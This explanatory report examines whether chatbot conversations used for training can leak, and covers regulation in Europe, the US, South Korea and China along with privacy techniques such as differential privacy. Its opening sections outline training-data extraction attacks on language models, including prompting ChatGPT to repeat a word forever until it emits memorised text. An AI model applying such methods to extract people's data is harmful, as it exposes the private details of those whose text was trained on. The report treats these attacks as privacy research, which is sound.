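In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover text from the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had the model generate hundreds of thousands of passages and looked for ones to which it assigned unusually high probability. Of the 1,800 they checked, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data. The copied text included names, phone numbers and logs of online chats. Some of it came from only one document, so a passage doesn't have to be widespread on the web for a model to memorize it.

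Later chatbots were harder to attack because developers had trained them to answer questions instead of continuing any text they were given. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got around this by asking the version of ChatGPT then available to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied directly from its training data. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages with about $200 of queries.

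Those passages came from the public web, which limits what the experiment can show about conversations. The researchers confirmed each match by finding the same text in a large collection of web data. If ChatGPT had reproduced somebody's private chat, they would have had nothing to compare it with. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a commercial model leaks conversations, though the company that trained it could check because it has the originals.

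#### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers probably use many conversations in the later stages of training, when a model can store text differently than in pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the chosen reply, including any personal details in it. In reinforcement learning, the model receives human judgement only as a score.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down conveys at most one bit of information, while a random ten-digit phone number contains log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33.2 bits. Teaching a model the number through ratings alone, deliberately or by accident, would therefore take at least 34 ratings, all bearing on that number. Prompts are a greater privacy risk because the chatbot may repeat a number from the user's message in its reply, and training may then make that reply more likely.

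Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that programming models were much less likely to memorize examples used for reward modelling and reinforcement learning than examples used directly for fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning usually didn't remove what a model had already memorized during fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested a method related to direct preference optimization, and it made the model more likely to repeat its training data than reinforcement learning did. Jin's team used direct preference optimization to learn from users' follow-up messages, so the methods that learn the most from a correction such as Ruth's may also be more likely to store her words.

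*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), by Barbero, Gu and colleagues, is less reassuring about reinforcement learning. When the researchers gave models only the marker that opens a user's turn, the models wrote user requests, many of which closely resembled examples from their fine-tuning or reinforcement learning data. The researchers compared the texts by meaning, and estimated that a search for near-identical wording would have found at most a tenth as much.

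The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Pappu's team tested whether a model would complete a training example, while Barbero's team also counted paraphrases. How much a paraphrase matters for privacy depends on which details it keeps. A version of Ruth's chat with a different phone number would not harm the pharmacist, but one that kept the island, the vet and the warfarin would still expose Ruth, even if every sentence were new.

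Both teams worked with models whose training data they could inspect. A large company mixes each chat with an enormous amount of other data and removes duplicates, so a single conversation is probably harder to extract from its models. The company could lower the risk further with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a model.

A chatbot built on private conversations has leaked them before. In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Iruda, built from billions of messages people had submitted to its relationship-advice apps. Users soon found Iruda repeating real names and addresses that the company had failed to remove from its stored text. But Iruda chose its replies from a bank of about 100 million stored sentences, so it could repeat people's words without having memorized them in its weights.

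No similar case involving a private conversation and a large American chatbot appears to be public. For an ordinary user, a leak through the model's weights is probably less likely than exposure through logs or human review, because the model would have to store one unusual text and someone would have to extract it. But such a leak is harder to repair, because the company can't simply delete the chat from a trained model.

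### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Conversations can contain valuable ideas as well as personal details. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the agents found an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses.

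Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there, which his team had been sharing with Claude. This raised the possibility that Claude had learned of the discovery from the team's chats, or that someone at Anthropic had read them.

According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, the match cast doubt on the claim that the AI had made the breakthrough independently. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested.

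Taken literally, Anthropic's statement about training is hard to reconcile with its consumer terms, which allow it to train on chats unless the user opts out. The statement would make more sense if it referred only to the models used in the search, or only to this team's chats. If the Copenhagen researchers had a commercial account, for example, Anthropic would have excluded their conversations from training by default. Anthropic could also have kept the right to train on consumers' chats but not yet used that right for those models.

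An innocent explanation seems more likely on the public evidence. Two groups that search the same kind of data can find the same pattern, as often happens in science. The training explanation requires that the chats entered the training data in time, and that the model retained an obscure idea from them well enough to use it in a search. That is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

Anthropic could settle much of the question by giving an independent investigator the dates of the chats, the account's training setting, the models' training records and the instructions its staff gave the agents. The Copenhagen team can't check these itself. A scientist who suspects that a chatbot has absorbed unpublished work therefore has to rely on the company's word, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

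De-identification would help little if the suspicion were ever correct. Removing the names from a chat about a previously unknown enzyme would still leave the discovery in the training data. Business plans, unpublished novels and software pose a similar problem, because the secret is the content of the chat rather than the author's identity.

### What people leave out

Even when nothing leaks, users who worry about privacy may get worse answers because they leave out facts that the chatbot needs. If Ruth had left out the warfarin to protect her privacy, even an excellent chatbot might have told her that ibuprofen was safe.

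Many people, including half of the leisure users in Grosse and Ebert's British survey, say they limit what they tell chatbots. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* found through interviews that some ChatGPT users left out details or made them up, while others asked only for general advice.

These reports are hard to reconcile with how much people disclosed in WildChat. Mireshghallah and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people can reveal as much to a chatbot as to another person, probably because the conversation seems anonymous and free of judgement. The mismatch may partly be because people guard information they recognise as sensitive, such as a bank password, but overlook the names in a letter they want translated. Some people probably also overestimate how careful they are.

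None of this shows that people hold back because of training. They might be worried about hackers, or about a partner who shares their laptop. Research on surveillance suggests that people change their behaviour when they learn someone may be watching. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. But fear of being investigated is stronger than most people's fear of helping to train a chatbot, so we can infer little from the size of that drop about how much training makes people hold back.

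A chatbot company could measure the effect directly by turning training off for a random group of users, telling them clearly, and comparing how much relevant detail they and a control group gave. If the first group described their symptoms more fully and received better advice, the default would be harming users in a way that counting leaks would not detect. No company appears to have published such an experiment.

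Withholding or misstating personal details also affects the data the developer collects. A 70-year-old who gives her age as 40 may receive advice that suits a 40-year-old, thank the chatbot and leave. If the developer then trains on the conversation, nothing in it will show that the advice was wrong for her.

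## What regulators and courts have done

Where Ruth lives mostly determines whether a company needs her agreement before it trains on her chat. In the European Union and the UK, a company must have a legal basis for any use of personal data. The United States has no general law of this kind, so regulators and judges there usually look at what a company promised its users and how clearly it informed them.

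### Consent and legitimate interests

The GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data, two of which matter most for training on chats. The UK has kept a very similar law since it left the EU.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. In the *Planet49* case of 2019, the EU's highest court ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, whose training switch was on by default, would probably not have obtained valid consent in Europe. But Anthropic relies on legitimate interests, so legally the switch is only a way to object.

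A company's legal basis largely determines whether it can train on users' chats by default. If it relies on consent, it needs each user to agree first, but legitimate interests requires no agreement.

OpenAI originally relied on its contract with the user as the legal basis for training. That basis covers only what a company must do to provide the service, and ChatGPT can answer a user's question without training on it. In April 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to choose between consent and legitimate interests instead, and the company chose legitimate interests.

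### The three-step test

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained in December 2024 how legitimate interests apply to AI models. Its Opinion 28/2024 sets out three steps:

1. The company identifies an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The Board gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example that could qualify.
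2. It checks that the processing is necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would do so just as well.
3. It weighs the interest against the rights and interests of the people whose data it uses, including the likely harm to them and what they could reasonably expect.

The first step is easy to pass, because a developer that wants its chatbot to warn people about drug interactions has a real interest in Ruth's chat.

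The second step is harder, and the experiments on user feedback are directly relevant to it. Jin's team improved a small model with volunteers' chats, and Anthropic reduced sycophancy with synthetic conversations. If volunteers' chats or invented examples work as well, training on everyone else's chats isn't necessary. A company could reply that those methods miss rare problems, or that the results came from small models. It would need evidence, and the large developers haven't published any.

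The third step depends largely on what Ruth could have expected. A task force of European regulators studying ChatGPT wrote in May 2024 that clearly telling users that OpenAI may train on their prompts counts in the company's favour. But Opinion 28/2024 adds that meeting the law's transparency requirements doesn't by itself mean people reasonably expect their data to be used that way. A sentence in a privacy policy that Ruth never opened is therefore weak evidence of what she expected.

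Safeguards can also help a company pass the balancing test. The Board's examples include masking personal details, leaving time between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out in advance without giving a reason. The Board doesn't treat an opt-out as enough on its own. It also didn't approve or reject any company's training in the opinion, and national regulators must decide each case.

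In May 2025 Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to Meta in a case mainly about public posts, refusing a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop the company from training on them. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative, and they gave weight to its safeguards, including the chance to object. The ruling was preliminary, and it is a poor guide to private chats like Ruth's, because people who post publicly on Facebook have already shown the text to strangers.

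The opinion also treats a finished model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, whether through an attack or ordinary use. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the company to fix the problem and, in serious cases, to delete the dataset or the model. That threat matters because a company can't easily remove a single chat from a model.

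### Health details and other special categories

Ruth's chat raises a further problem because it reveals that she takes warfarin. Article 9 of the GDPR treats health data as a *special category*, along with data on religion, sexual orientation and political opinions, and bans the use of such data unless one of a short list of conditions applies. The list includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. It also includes information that a person has "manifestly made public", which Ruth hasn't done by typing it into a private chat.

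No condition on the list fits model training neatly, as the lawyer Alex Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, explains in a comparison of British and EU guidance. For web scraping, the European Data Protection Board has proposed a partial way out. Its draft guidelines suggest that special category data which a developer collects incidentally may sometimes escape the strict ban. The developer would have to meet four conditions:

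- its processing resembles that of a search engine;
- it didn't intend to collect the data;
- it would have found it genuinely difficult to tell beforehand that it would do so;
- it takes steps to prevent the data from spreading.

Chat logs fit these conditions badly. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot knows that people will ask it about their illnesses, and designs many of its safety tests on that assumption. It also collects the chats directly from its users, which is different from indexing the web. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, so de-identification helps if it makes a chat anonymous, but removing Ruth's name wouldn't be enough.

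The European Commission proposed a broader solution in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for using personal data to develop AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. Another would allow some special category data to remain in AI training data if the company tries to avoid collecting it and removes what it finds. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company could instead prevent the data from appearing in the model's outputs or being disclosed to others.

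This would mostly write existing practice into law for ordinary chats, but it would change more for chats like Ruth's, because companies could use an argument that Article 9 currently rules out. They would still have to argue that health details in a chatbot's logs are "leftover" when users supply them every day.

Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must approve the proposal. In October 2026 Jameson still called special category data a problem "without a solution", and Irish regulators were still applying the existing rules in December. So a company that trains on European users' health questions today can't rely on the omnibus.

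### The right to object

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons "relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The law lets people object without giving a reason only when the processing is for direct marketing.

The switches in ChatGPT and Claude go further than this minimum, since Ruth can turn training off without giving a reason. Meta's objection form for Europe is closer to the text of the law. Whether people are given a form or a switch probably affects how many refuse.

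The exceptions that allow training after a user has opted out are harder to justify. OpenAI can argue that a user who clicks thumbs-down is making a new choice that covers the rated conversation. That argument is weaker for Google, which collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback, because the user may have objected to training on those chats. No regulator appears to have ruled on either practice.

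Objecting also works best before training. If Ruth's objection succeeds, she can ask the company to erase her data, but the company may already have separated the chat from her account. European law then excuses it from granting certain rights, including erasure, unless she supplies information that lets it find her data, such as the text of her question if she still has it. Her right to have data erased from the finished model depends on whether the model still contains her personal data, which is what companies and regulators most often disagree about.

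The pharmacist has the same right, because his email contains his personal data, but he would first have to find out that Ruth pasted it.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to act against a major chatbot. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for training on that data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding clearer notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to training on their data.

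That week, OpenAI also introduced the first setting that let ChatGPT users turn off training and history, and made it available worldwide. The company didn't credit the Garante, and it also had commercial reasons to add the setting. Still, the timing suggests that the Italian regulator hastened this worldwide change.

In its formal case, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data before identifying a suitable legal basis and hadn't told people enough about it. It also faulted the company for not reporting the March 2023 bug that exposed chat titles. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision.

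The largest European penalty over a chatbot's training data no longer stands, but the controls that OpenAI introduced during the four-week block remain in place. A temporary order that cuts a company off from its users may influence it more than a fine that takes 20 months to impose and is overturned 15 months later.

### Ireland, from public posts to private messages

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead regulator for the whole EU. The DPC became OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, after OpenAI set up an Irish company.

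In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the country's High Court for an urgent order against X, which had been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X had switched the setting on without asking them. The DPC had never used its power to seek such an order before. Within days, X agreed to stop using posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made that promise permanent in September, and the DPC dropped the case.

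The settlement protected about three months of posts but did not decide whether X's legal basis was valid. The DPC therefore asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position, and the Board responded with Opinion 28/2024. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into how X had used public posts to train Grok.

Most of the DPC's work on AI happens before a product's launch and never reaches a court. Between 2021 and 2025 its staff examined about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X, according to the DPC's *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). Most of these reviews ended in recommendations. The full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes the process as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Early review helps because a company can change a training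 plan far more easily than a trained model. But outsiders mostly have to trust the regulator's account of what the reviews achieved.

The most important result so far is a commitment by several companies not to train their models on private communications. In a statement on AI agents on 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) disclosed that the companies had planned to train on data from private messages that agents could reach, and that they made the commitment after talks with the DPC. An agent connected to someone's email, for instance, can read what their friends and colleagues wrote, and those people probably don't know that the agent exists.

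The DPC criticised the companies' notices and said the training itself breaks the GDPR, calling it "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". An opt-out wouldn't have protected users' friends and colleagues, who don't control the setting.

However, the statement doesn't name the companies, so a user can't tell which agents the promise covers. The DPC has said it will check compliance and act if necessary, but the commitments are not a court order. They cover only messages that an agent draws from a connected service, so if Ruth copies the pharmacist's email into a chat herself, the same words may still enter training.

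The commitments on special category data are weaker. DPC staff secured promises from several companies not to train on it, and discussions continue. For everything else, the regulator reminded people of their right to opt out and encouraged them to read the companies' policies. It evidently considers training on private messages unlawful whatever the setting, but thinks training on ordinary chats can be acceptable if users can opt out.

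### The UK's agreements with ten developers

The UK regulator, the ICO, has also preferred negotiation. It first published guidance in April 2023, listing questions that developers of generative AI should ask themselves, and began a five-part consultation in January 2024 (*Information Commissioner’s Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*). In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise 11 companies, chosen for their market share, their risk of breaking the rules and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

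On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the 11 companies had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok, which was still under way. That investigation also covers X and examines how the companies processed personal data and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and video (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*), so it isn't mainly about training on chats.

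The ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis, be open about what they do, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ten companies' changes include clearer information, better ways to exercise rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

The two published examples, both from Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, are modest, and neither turns training off for anyone. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of a model's development. This could help someone like Ruth's pharmacist, who never signed up for a chatbot, if he thought to look for it. Apple said it would add details about its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents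 and its legitimate interests assessment.

The ICO acknowledges that current ways of training foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government. Privacy Laws & Business also quotes the ICO as hoping that better privacy technology will make compliance easier.

A regulator that knows it can't force every company to retrain its models may get more from them by working patiently. But a company could conclude that it can continue a practice that may be illegal as long as it cooperates, because it will probably only have to improve its privacy notice. The announcement sets no deadline for the training itself to comply.

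The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says that before Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain in November 2026, the regulator told the company that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. The statement does not include a ban on training on private messages like the one Ireland's DPC announced ten days later, though British users may benefit if a company applies its promise to the DPC across Europe.

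### American rules on promises, children and disclosure

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on data they already held could be both unfair and deceptive. Its staff objected most to retroactive changes, where a company applies new terms to data it collected under an earlier promise.

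When Anthropic changed its default in 2025, it avoided most of that problem by notifying users and including only new or resumed chats. The warning may have influenced this design, although Anthropic hasn't said so, but it didn't stop the change. American law generally allows a company to move from opt-in to opt-out if it tells people openly and doesn't apply the change to their old data.

The warning also isn't a binding rule. To enforce it, the FTC would have to bring a case and prove that a particular company misled or unfairly harmed its users.

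The FTC's remedies have sometimes gone further than European ones. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about its facial recognition feature, to delete the models it had built from their photos. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The settlement also barred it from training its algorithms on recordings it had to delete. The Alexa case is the closest American precedent for chatbots, because the data came from people talking to an assistant.

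Children under 13 have stronger protection. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a company needs a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's data if its service is aimed at children or it knows the user is under 13. The FTC updated its rule under the act in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of it by 22 April 2026. A company now needs separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to others, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. The rule also bans keeping children's data indefinitely.

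This is a true opt-in rule, but it doesn't protect 14-year-olds, and a company whose general chatbot bars under-13s can argue that it doesn't know which users have lied about their age.

State laws mostly require disclosure. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI, including where the data came from, when they collected it and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued to block the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to disclose whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models.

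These laws could settle some of the doubt about whether companies that say they "may train" on chats actually do. They don't give Ruth a way to refuse, and she won't be able to tell from a high-level summary whether a company used her chat. Another California law, AB 1008, may matter more to her in the long run. It confirms that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, which gives Californians an argument that their deletion rights extend to models.

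### When a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York temporarily reduced users' control over their data by ordering OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted the logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. The order covered consumers' deleted and temporary chats and much of the API traffic, but not the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT.

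OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in late September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

None of this allowed OpenAI to train on the chats. But the preserved logs could still have included conversations from users who had opted out of training and deleted all their chats. The case is a reason to doubt any privacy promise that depends on deletion, because a court can stop a company from deleting data.

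### Lawsuits by users

Several groups of users have sued AI companies over the privacy of their chats. Their claims are unproven, and most of the cases are at an early stage.

Two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Their complaint overlaps with Cox's reporting on Project Lily. Another proposed class action accuses OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and training its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. A class action is "proposed" until a judge allows the plaintiffs to represent the other users.

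OpenAI can point out that it publicly discloses both training and human review. It used a similar defence in another case, in which a user claims that it wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company argued in August 2026 that she had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which say it may disclose prompts to others. That dispute isn't about training, but if agreeing to the terms counts as consent to everything in them, most users have also consented to training.

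A ruling against xAI suggests that this defence won't always work. xAI tried to move a Grok user's privacy lawsuit to Texas, where its terms require users to sue. A federal judge in California refused, finding that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The judge was deciding only where the case should be heard, but if users never properly saw the terms, it is hard to see how they could prove consent to training. Companies that make everyone click through a clear screen, as Anthropic did, would be in a stronger position.

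Plaintiffs have also sued under California's wiretapping law, which dates from 1967 and allows damages of $5,000 for each violation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon alleged that Google had listened to their calls through its customer service software. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed. She reasoned that Google could count as an outside eavesdropper if it was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models, even without proof that it had done so. Other judges have read the law more narrowly. If her reading prevails, excluding business chats from training by default may not protect a provider that still has the technical means to use them.

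Lawsuits can also rest on a misunderstanding. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer alleged that the company had disclosed users' private messages for AI training. The plaintiff withdrew the case about a week later, after LinkedIn showed the lawyers evidence that it hadn't used the messages. The allegation had been plausible because LinkedIn's privacy terms were vague, and only the company could disprove it.

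### South Korea and China

In April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab, the maker of the Iruda chatbot, 103.3 million won (roughly $90,000) for training on conversations. The terms of the apps that had collected the messages mentioned using data to develop new services, which is about as general as "improve our services" in a modern privacy policy. The commission decided that such general wording didn't amount to agreement to build a chatbot from private messages.

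In March 2024 the commission examined the large language models of companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean firm Naver. It found that people were reading users' prompts to correct and label them. It recommended that the companies tell users this clearly and make it easy for them to delete their prompts. Two years later, many ChatGPT users still seemed not to know about human review. The recommendation carried no fine, and companies could keep training on users' conversations by default.

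The commission achieved more with DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 while officials examined it. DeepSeek had been training on users' prompts without letting them refuse, and it added an opt-out during the inspection. As in Italy, the change came while access to the service was restricted.

China regulates in unusual detail how users opt out of training. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, generative AI services must let users turn off training on what they type, in no more than four clicks from the main screen. Providers can still train on this input by default, but they can't hide the opt-out behind a form in a help article.

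China goes further for services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users, such as companion chatbots. A draft from December 2025 would have banned training on users' interactions or sensitive personal information without their *separate consent*, meaning agreement to that use alone rather than to a bundle of terms. The final measures took effect in July 2026 and keep a consent requirement for sensitive information. Companion chatbots are a sensible place to start, because lonely users may tell them more than they would tell a search engine. The measures don't cover an ordinary assistant that answers a question about ibuprofen, and they don't limit the Chinese state's own access to chats.

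### Which interventions changed a default

An intervention can help users without changing the default, by improving what a company tells them, making it easier to refuse or keeping certain data out of training altogether. The table sorts the main cases by what happened to users who did nothing.

| Intervention | Main result | Effect on a user who does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's block of ChatGPT, 2023 | Objection form and clearer notices | None; training stays on |
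| Ireland's case against X, 2024 | X stops using about three months of public posts | Those posts stay out; later ones may not |
| Ireland's talks on agents, 2026 | Companies drop plans to train on private messages | Messages stay out |
| UK programme, 2026 | Better notices, rights and risk assessments | None announced |
| FTC's Alexa settlement, 2023 | Amazon can't train on recordings it must delete | Those recordings stay out |
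| US children's privacy rule, 2025 | Separate parental consent for disclosure to train AI | Under-13s' data isn't disclosed for training |
| California's AB 2013 and Connecticut's law | Public disclosure | None |
| South Korea's inspection of DeepSeek, 2025 | New opt-out | None; training stays on |
| China's rules on human-like services, 2026 | Consent before training on sensitive information | Sensitive information stays out |

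None of these interventions stopped a company with a major chatbot from training on adults' ordinary conversations by default. The largest recent change to that default came in 2025, when Anthropic abandoned opt-in, and no regulator reversed it.

The exceptions concern only young children, people who write private messages, and users who confide in an AI companion. An opt-out is an obviously poor safeguard for each of these groups. A child can't be expected to use it, and a person who emails someone else never sees it. For a typical adult, regulators can reason that an opt-out is available.

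Better notice probably changes less than regulators hope. If only a small minority of users refuse to let their conversations be used for training, a clearer privacy policy will mostly inform people who already read privacy policies. A notice on the chat screen would do more than another document. Notice still has some value, since journalists, researchers and lawyers can use it to hold a company to its word, and the ruling against xAI shows that a company can lose in court for hiding its terms.

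A regulator could most easily change the default for everyone through the rules on special category data. If a binding decision required a company to get explicit consent before training on health details in chats, the company could try to filter out every mention of illness, religion and sexuality, although users mention these in requests about quite different things. Or it could ask people before training on any of their chats.

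## Ways to learn from users with less exposure

Several techniques let a developer learn from chats like Ruth's while exposing less of them, but each loses some of the information that makes real conversations useful.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What it protects | What alignment loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Users' chats or ratings | A trained model | Each record, up to a set limit | Rare facts and unusual preferences |
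| Aggregate analysis | Users' chats | Descriptions and counts of groups | Individual chats, from staff and outsiders | Rare failures and exact wording |
| Panels and donated chats | Volunteers' chats | Ordinary training data | Everyone who didn't volunteer | Whatever volunteers don't talk about |
| Simulated users | Instructions to a model | Invented conversations | Real users, unless the simulator copies them | Vague requests, annoyance and surprises |
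| On-device processing | Chats on the user's own device | Replies, sometimes also weight changes | Chats, from the company | Nearly everything, unless the device reports back |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted chats | Whatever the approved program releases | Chats, from the server's operator | Depends on the program |

### Limiting what one chat can change

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. It requires some randomness, so that the same data could produce many different models. Let *D* be a dataset that includes Ruth's chat, and *D*′ the same dataset without it. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible outcomes *S*:

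Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Pr stands for probability, and ∈ means "is in". *S* could be the set of all models that would reveal to a stranger that the island's vet takes warfarin. The condition must also hold with the two datasets swapped. *ε* (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget forces the two probabilities closer together.

With *ε* = 1, including Ruth's chat can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*, or about 2.7. With *ε* = 8, the factor is about 2,981. Suppose a model that had never seen her chat would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the warfarin, perhaps through a lucky guess. Leaving *δ* aside, training on the chat could raise that chance to 2.7 in 10,000 with *ε* = 1, or to 30% with *ε* = 8. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the limit allows, so a model trained with *ε* = 8 may be fairly safe, although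 the mathematics doesn't prove it.

The second number, *δ* (delta), allows the limit to fail in rare cases, and it has to be tiny. A program that published one random chat out of every thousand would satisfy the definition with *δ* = 1/1,000, even though it exposed somebody every time. Developers therefore usually set *δ* well below one divided by the number of people in the data, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). Privacy losses also add up across models. If a company trains two models on Ruth's chat with *ε* = 1 each, her total can reach 2, so a company that reuses chats for years has to count the loss from every model.

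The usual method modifies ordinary training by limiting how much each example can shift the model's weights, then adding random noise to the combined shift from a large batch of examples. Despite the noise, the model can still learn a pattern that thousands of chats share, such as a preference for warnings about drug interactions, but it should not learn a phone number from a single chat.

#### One message or one user

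The guarantee depends on what the developer counts as a record. If each chat is a record and *ε* is 1, the limit for ten of Ruth's chats together is *e*^10, or about 22,000, which guarantees very little. To protect Ruth herself, the developer has to treat everything she wrote as one record and cap her total influence. That takes more noise, which lowers quality unless there are many more users. Even this wouldn't hide a fact that also appears in other people's chats, for example if her neighbours ask who will treat their sheep while the vet's back is bad.

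Google's VaultGemma, a small model with one billion weights, was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start when it was released in 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a privacy budget of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), so the guarantee doesn't cover everything one person contributed. The training data was web pages, code and scientific articles. A developer could apply the same method to chats, but a long conversation would count as several sequences.

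With this protection, the model showed no detectable memorization when given the openings of about a million training passages, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison showed some. But the protection also greatly reduced the model's quality.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, trained normally | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
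| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Claims in generated articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in generated articles about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma about five years behind ordinary models. The noise also makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computing power, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement.

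The last two rows of the table come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, which predates the Wikipedia articles in the test. Privately trained models made false claims about things they had failed to learn, rather than leaving them out. The researchers found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which may explain some of the errors.

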